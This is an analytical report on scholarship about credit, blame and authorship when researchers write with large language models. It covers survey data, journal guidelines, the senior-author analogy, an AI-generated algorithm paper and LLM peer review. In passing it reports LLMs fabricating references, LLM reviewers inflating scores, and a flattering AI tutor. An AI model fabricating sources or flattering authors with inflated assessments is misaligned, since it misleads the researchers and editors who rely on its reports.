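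Nyholm, a co-author of the Comment on credit and blame, raised the objection most relevant to Porsdam Mann's central question. He argued that a fully competent AUTOGEN would be less like an enhancement of the scholar than a "digital twin", a separate co-author whose work the scholar cannot claim. Experts on the philosopher Saul Kripke do not enhance his work by writing papers in his style. If a researcher lets experts on their past papers write a new one, then lightly edits and signs it, the experts deserve most of the credit. The researcher seems to deserve no more credit when a model takes the experts' place.

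The authors pointed out that biomedical research often works much like this. Junior colleagues draft a paper that builds on the laboratory leader's earlier work, and the leader edits it and signs as senior author. Porsdam Mann later developed this comparison into guidance on using LLMs. Renaissance painters also took credit for their assistants' work. Unlike the assistants, an AUTOGEN loses nothing when someone else takes the credit. The authors concluded that credit should be proportional to the quality and degree of co-creation, except for scholars whose impairments prevent them from writing. They argued that fairness and inclusion would justify letting those scholars claim the work even if the model did most of it.

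The comparison with assistants shows only that the user wrongs nobody by taking the credit, not that the user has earned it. Readers and hiring committees also rely on authorship to learn what a person can do. The proportional rule is more convincing, but it limits the promised gain in productivity, because scholars who do more of the work themselves deserve more credit but save less time. The exception for impairment is humane, but it concerns what institutions should recognise and leaves open whether the scholar has earned the credit in Nyholm's sense.

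### What people in four countries thought

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested how the public assigns credit and blame. They ran a preregistered experiment in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore between July and September 2023. The final sample was 1,802 participants after exclusions, mostly for failed comprehension or attention checks.

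Each participant read one of six versions of a story about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin produces the post with a standard LLM, with a personalized LLM fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing, or without an LLM, using information from the internet. The post turns out to be either useful to many people or full of harmful disinformation. Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. In Singapore, a programming error spoiled the versions without an LLM, so the researchers discarded those answers.

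The table shows the differences between average ratings, in points. The figures in brackets are Cohen's d, which is the difference divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Country | Credit lost with a standard LLM, compared with no LLM | Credit gained with a personalized LLM, compared with a standard one | Blame added by a standard LLM, compared with no LLM | Blame added by a personalized LLM, compared with a standard one |
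|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18.5 (0.74) | 14.3 (0.58) | 11.4 (0.67) | 1.8 (0.11) |
| United States | 24.7 (0.96) | 17.6 (0.68) | 5.5 (0.33) | −2.7 (−0.16) |
| China | 11.8 (0.59) | 5.1 (0.26) | −3.1 (−0.20) | 5.3 (0.34) |
| Singapore | no data | 17.6 (0.68) | no data | 3.7 (0.18) |

Using a standard LLM significantly reduced the credit Robin received in all three countries where a comparison was made. Personalization restored much of that credit everywhere except China, where the gain was not statistically significant. Some participants explained that the personalized output came from Robin's own past work. Blame depended much less on the tool. One American participant explained, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

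There were two exceptions on blame. British participants blamed Robin more for using either LLM than for writing the post by hand. Chinese participants blamed Robin slightly more for using the personalized LLM than the standard one, though this difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for experience with LLMs and attitudes to technology. The researchers suggest people may have assumed the personalized LLM had picked up faults from Robin's own writing. That could explain the Chinese result, but not why British participants also blamed Robin more for using the standard LLM.

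In every condition, people gave more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one, even when Robin used no LLM, so that difference alone is not evidence of an effect of AI. The researchers also warn that the credit and blame scales may not be comparable. Using a standard LLM lowered credit without lowering blame, which is better evidence for their theory. In Britain it also raised blame, which the theory had not predicted.

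Earp and colleagues report that Robin received about as much credit with a personalized LLM as without one. Average credit was 4 to 7 points lower with the personalized LLM. These differences were not statistically significant, but with roughly 70 to 100 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

They also suggest that personalization may partly close the achievement gap and make authorship and intellectual property easier to claim. This moves too quickly from what people judge to what users deserve. Robin did no more work on the post with a personalized LLM than with a standard one, and only skimmed it in both cases. By their own rule that credit should follow co-creation, Robin deserves little credit in either case. The participants may have been right that past effort counts, but a survey cannot settle Nyholm's objection that writing the old papers does not earn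 the credit for a new one.

*Owning what one did not make*, a more recent paper on the psychology of working with AI, distinguishes justified responsibility from the blame an audience assigns. *What Makes Creation Human?* conflates the two when it bases the user's disadvantage on the public's habit of crediting the system with the good parts. Better disclosure of what users did could help those who worked hard with an LLM but receive too little credit. Users who did very little deserve the low credit they get, and could earn more only by doing more of the work.

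## Proposals for using AI in research and medicine, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 Porsdam Mann and his co-authors published "Guidelines for ethical use and acknowledgement of large language models in academic writing" in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The paper proposes how much of the work scholars must do themselves when they write with an LLM, if credit depends on how much they did. Porsdam Mann led the paper with Timo Minssen, the director of CeBIL, and their co-authors included Savulescu, Earp and the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen.

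### Three conditions for writing with an LLM

The guidelines set three conditions, which CeBIL (2024) summarises:

1. Authors must check what the LLM produced and guarantee the accuracy and integrity of the work.
2. Each author must make a substantial intellectual contribution, beyond processing the LLM's output.
3. Authors must acknowledge their use of AI, following the standards of their field and without undue burden.

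The paper also includes a template statement for manuscripts. The University of Oxford's *New ethical framework to help navigate use of AI in academic research* presents it as a practical tool for meeting the conditions. Authors who sign the statement declare that they followed ethical guidelines on AI, that each of them contributed substantially, and that they vetted the work and take responsibility for it.

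Porsdam Mann told Sjøgren that these were the group's own proposals, drawn from existing standards, and that no institution had backed them. He compared the LLM to a junior author whose work a senior colleague has to answer for. The human contribution could be text, ideas, data or even skilled prompting, and he saw no reason to require a larger contribution just because an LLM was involved. Researchers who run experiments will nearly always meet this condition, but a philosopher or literary critic might not, because an LLM could write the whole article.

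The third condition requires authors always to acknowledge using an LLM, but they need to say which one and how they used it only if readers need this to reproduce, evaluate or understand the work. Porsdam Mann argued that stricter requirements would burden researchers who use LLMs, while weaker ones would undermine trust in their research. He also said that the origin of an idea is irrelevant as long as it advances science, but that readers have to know if an LLM produced the data, for example by simulating the participants in a psychology experiment or estimating the number of bears in Norway.

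Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, gives some support to his worry about burdens. Loi points to research in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, and argues that people who write the most important papers have the strongest motive to understate their AI use. But Loi concludes the opposite, that ethicists should publish a detailed record of how they worked. With LLMs, readers can no longer infer from a philosopher's prose that the philosopher did the thinking.

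The light rule works well for judging a paper, since an argument is equally sound whoever thought of it, but badly for deciding how much credit its author deserves. A philosopher who acknowledges only using an LLM may have had it correct the grammar or supply the thesis. Other proposals require more detail. *AI and authorship* requires the tool, version, provider, dates and tasks. The sociologist Robert Braun wants authors to specify where AI shaped each human contribution, according to the IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* has a simpler solution, which Earp helped to announce in 2025. Authors declare no use, limited use of a stated kind or substantial use. This takes little effort and gives readers much of the information they need to assign credit.

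### The senior author analogy

*Authorship Without Writing* (2025) asks whether someone can be the author of a research paper without writing any of it. Clint Hurshman, a philosopher at NUS, is the first author, and his co-authors are Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Earp.

The argument rests on a comparison of two imaginary professors. Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, a thesis, a rough structure and some citations. Charlie writes a draft and revises it in response to Smith's criticism. Smith then checks the argument and the references, judges that the paper adds something to the field, and signs as senior author. Jones does exactly the same with an LLM, also called Charlie, discloses this and signs alone. The premises are that Smith counts as an author of her paper and that, if she does, Jones must count as an author too. It follows that Jones is the author of the paper she submits.

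The first premise relies on the medical journal editors' four criteria for authorship. Smith meets all four because she helps to design the work, revises the draft critically, approves the final version and takes responsibility for it. Hurshman and colleagues stress that authorship in research is a technical notion that covers many kinds of work. One 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccination had more than 15,000 authors, and requiring each to write some of the text would have excluded most of them. Hurshman and colleagues do not extend the claim to poetry or fiction, where finding the words is much of the work.

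For the second premise, they argue that Jones contributes exactly what Smith does. Unlike Jones, Smith also trains a young researcher. That may be a good reason for universities to discourage LLMs, but it does not make Jones's contribution to the paper smaller. They add that researchers who cannot afford a postdoc might gain a collaborator.

Jones qualifies as an author only because she supplies the idea, directs the drafting, reviews the result critically and vouches for it. Someone who puts their name to output they have not read is not an author. Jones probably has more checking to do than Smith, since LLMs invent things. The paper cites a 2023 test in which only 7 per cent of ChatGPT's medical references were correct and 47 per cent did not exist, though it calls the figures somewhat outdated. An LLM also cannot take responsibility for its share of the work, so Jones may have to take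 responsibility for all of it, and the authors suggest that in that respect she may be more of an author than Smith.

They conclude that journals must either recognise Jones as an author or rewrite the rules, in which case many people who now count as authors would probably lose that status. But a journal could change its rules without excluding those people, by requiring that at least one named author of each paper wrote the text. Smith would remain an author because Charlie, the postdoc who wrote the draft, is also a named author, but Jones could not publish alone. Hurshman and colleagues consider a similar rule for accountability, under which at least one human must answer for each part of a paper. A journal would have to explain why writing matters enough to justify the same kind of rule.

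The analogy with senior authorship is also weakest in fields such as philosophy, where it is most needed because an LLM could draft the entire paper. Senior authorship is much less established there than in laboratories, where an LLM can do only part of the work. The paper itself cites figures showing that conceptual papers in bioethics had an average of 1.35 authors, and that only 17 per cent of papers in major philosophy journals in 2021 had more than one.

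Hurshman and colleagues can still accept the 2023 claim that using AI lowers credit, because a person either is or is not an author, while credit comes in degrees. They say that Jones is "probably less authorial" than someone who conceives and writes a paper alone, and that she should disclose the LLM for this reason. The difficulty arises when universities read a list of publications, because Jones appears as the only author, while Smith, who did the same work, shares the credit with her postdoc. They treat this as a reason to list the LLM as an author but do not commit to doing so. In 2023 Porsdam Mann and his co-authors had placed such LLMs in the acknowledgements. *The Ethics of Generative AI* groups the paper with proposals for co-authorship between people and AI, but the paper's main argument concerns only the human and leaves the LLM's status open.

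Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, reject AI authorship because current systems cannot bear moral responsibility. They say that if a system would do nearly all the work and no human would qualify as an author, humans should contribute more from the beginning.

### Should editors care who wrote it?

In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, published in July 2026, Udo Schuklenk, who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century, argued that editors should leave questions of authorship alone. He was answering a call for commentaries by "Brian Earp and colleagues", very probably the 2026 editorial "Death, authorship, and generative AI" by Earp, Porsdam Mann, Sawai and Wangmo. According to Loi, the editorial warns that in some cases neither the human nor the AI may meet the traditional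 criteria for authorship. It offers five possible bases for authorship (composition, ideation, direction, sustained engagement and accountability) and invites others to choose among them. Schuklenk was therefore responding to the open question of what authorship should be based on, not to the senior author analogy, although his argument affects both.

In his view, a journal's job is to certify that a manuscript makes a competent and original contribution. Journals often deliberately withhold authors' names from reviewers. Editors cannot reliably tell who wrote the sentences, because detection software fails after light editing and wrongly flags people writing in a second language, and nobody can verify authors' own accounts. Some authors now send him two or three full-length manuscripts a week. He argues that a journal needs a guarantor, an identifiable person who warrants that the claims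 are accurate and the sources genuine, and who faces professional consequences if they are not, while universities and funders can work out who deserves the credit.

This is close to the first condition of the 2024 guidelines, and other editors share his doubts about enforcement. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an account of an editors' panel, a panelist named Xie also argued that journals cannot police AI use and should judge the scholarship on its merits. But Xie wanted authors to be open about using AI and to own the intellectual work.

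The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted an article in July 2026 because it contained fake AI-generated references, according to Leiter Reports' *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026). An article in Schuklenk's own journal had exposed them, which supports his view that checking the content is what matters. But the check came after publication, and the author had reportedly submitted from a Yahoo email address. Requiring a guarantor deters carelessness only if the journal knows who that person is and somebody can penalise them.

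Resnik and colleagues answer the point about policing by noting that editors could never reliably spot ghostwriters either, and ghostwriting was still wrong. Schuklenk could agree, since he objects only to editors acting as investigators. But his plan has a practical problem, because hiring committees are even less able than editors to find out how someone wrote a paper. If they are to assign the credit, somebody has to collect a declaration from the authors, most obviously when they submit the manuscript.

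Porsdam Mann, Earp and Anne-Sophie Guernon had an AI draft a 2026 essay called "A substantial human contribution: Do we deserve to be authors of this essay?". They claimed authorship, said the claim was open to dispute and attached the full record of how they had produced the text. According to Loi, they still doubt that journals could require such records, because honest authors would bear the burden while others misdescribed what they had done.

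### A test case from computer science

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) on a new paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song about a problem that had been open for decades. The paper gives a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method uses no randomness and takes time proportional to the size of the network. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", the model GPT-6.2 Astra, and described their own role as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Neither Hurshman and colleagues nor Schuklenk discusses this case, so the application of their proposals to it is this report's own.

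The senior author analogy does not settle whether these three are authors. Jones supplied her paper's thesis and structure, while these three say that the main ideas came from the AI. They meet three of the four criteria, because simplifying a proof is a serious form of critical revision, and they approved the paper and answer for it. They may not meet the first criterion, a substantial contribution to conception or design. If choosing a problem or tidying a solution is enough, almost anyone who carefully checks an AI's work is an author, and the criterion excludes very few people. If it is not enough, the paper has no author, and the concern about authorless work raised in the editorial was justified.

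Schuklenk's proposal is easy to apply to this case because three named experts guarantee the result, and referees can check each step of the proof without knowing where it came from. But mathematics suits his approach unusually well, because referees cannot check interviews or laboratory measurements in the same way and have to rely more on the people who report them.

Neither proposal would have ensured that readers learned who had the paper's ideas. Schuklenk would not investigate. Porsdam Mann thinks the source of an idea does not matter, so a plain acknowledgement of the model would have been enough for him, and readers might then have credited the breakthrough to the three humans. The authors volunteered the information, but a scholar competing for a job may not.

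In *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output* (2026), Shane Ryan makes a proposal that fits the spanning-tree paper better. He argues that people who list themselves as authors of AI-generated research mislead readers even if they disclose the AI. He wants journals to create a "Research-Discovery Report", whose human author takes credit for finding, checking and reporting the result. But Ryan would also require authors to submit their prompts and other records, and Porsdam Mann expects that kind of burden to make researchers hide their AI use.

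### LLMs as peer reviewers

When researchers write papers faster, journals have more to review. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (2025), Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues recommend limited trials in which LLMs help human reviewers with defined tasks. Journals would decide in advance how to measure success and would disclose what the AI did. Human reviewers would remain fully responsible for their reports.

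Much of the case rests on how badly peer review works now. In one experiment, reviewers found an average of two of the eight weaknesses that researchers had planted in a manuscript, and 16 per cent of reviewers found none. Agreement between reviewers averages about 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At five Elsevier journals, the share of invitations that reviewers accepted fell from 43.6 per cent in 2010 to 30.9 per cent in 2017. The authors reasonably argue that journals should compare AI with this record rather than with an ideal reviewer.

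The evidence for LLMs is more limited. In a study of more than 5,000 papers, 57.4 per cent of researchers found GPT-4's reviews helpful. For submissions to *Nature* journals, the overlap between its comments and a human reviewer's was 30.9 per cent, compared with 28.6 per cent between two human reviewers. The paper cites only two preliminary studies on detecting errors. In one of them, GPT-4 identified deliberate mistakes in 7 of 13 short computer science papers. More elaborate systems did better than a single LLM. One that divided the work among several LLMs produced 3.7 good comments per paper, compared with 1.7 from a single LLM.

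These results provide little evidence about the most important question, whether an LLM would stop a bad paper. Human reviewers hardly agree with one another, so matching them is a modest achievement, and a helpful review can still miss a fatal flaw. An audit in August 2026 found that LLM reviewers missed errors and inflated scores. The 2025 paper had already noted that general-purpose LLMs rate papers too generously. It described OpenReviewer, an LLM fine-tuned on 79,000 expert reviews, as a possible remedy because its ratings were closer to those of humans. The audit makes it seem less likely that LLMs will catch what people miss, but it is also a reason to run trials, which can reveal such faults before a journal relies on the software.

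Porsdam Mann and colleagues also discuss an experiment with nearly 9,000 evaluations of economics papers, in which LLMs favoured men, famous economists and prominent institutions. They argue that human reviewers have similar biases, and that developers can test an LLM thousands of times and correct it. This is an advantage, but an LLM used by hundreds of journals could reject the same unusual paper at all of them, whereas a biased human reviewer affects only the papers they review.

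If LLMs can write papers and help to review them, counting publications becomes a poor way to judge a researcher. Hosseini, Earp and colleagues, with Porsdam Mann as third author, point out in *Generative AI can and should accelerate research evaluation reform* (2026) that the count also becomes less fair, because AI can speed up almost all of a theorist's work, while a botanist who classifies plants in a remote ecosystem still has to go there. They want evaluators to give more weight to two "distinctly human" contributions: judgements that a researcher makes and answers for, and relationships such as mentoring and work with communities. They admit that researchers can use AI to embellish descriptions of both, so they ask evaluators to read the work closely and hear from the people a researcher has mentored or worked with. This is sensible, but it would take more time from senior academics,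 whose shortage of time was a main reason for bringing LLMs into peer review.

### Patients' wishes and relationships with AI

Earp led two more papers with Porsdam Mann as second author. The first, published in 2024, applies the idea behind AUTOGEN to medicine. When patients can no longer decide for themselves, relatives often have to guess what they would have wanted. Earlier researchers had proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from the preferences of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that such statistics do not reflect the patient's own values. Earp, Porsdam Mann and their co-authors therefore proposed a personalized version, an LLM fine-tuned on material from the patient, such as past treatment decisions. It would be more likely to reflect the patient's own reasons and could relieve relatives of some of the burden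 of deciding.

One objection is that people's wishes can change when they fall ill. Someone who wrote at 50 that life in a wheelchair would be unbearable may find it bearable at 70, and an LLM trained mostly on the earlier writing would give a wrong answer that seemed authoritative. Relatives can make the same mistake, but they may also have seen the patient adapt.

"Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation" (2025) has dozens of authors, including Savulescu and the psychologist Margaret Clark. They argue that how an AI should behave depends on the social role it fills. People expect friends to care for them without keeping track of favours, shopkeepers to trade fairly, and teachers to combine authority with concern. An AI tutor that flatters its pupil is therefore a bad tutor, even if the same warmth would suit a companion. The authors also recognise that AI differs from people in ways that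 affect these roles, since it does not tire and presumably feels nothing.

The proposal is easiest to apply to products with a single purpose. A general chatbot may correct a student's essay, comfort her about a break-up and recommend a laptop in the same conversation. Each role has its own norms, and these can conflict. For example, trusting the chatbot as a confidant can make her less careful about its product recommendations. Designers would need a rule for which role takes priority, and the norms of ordinary human relationships do not provide one.
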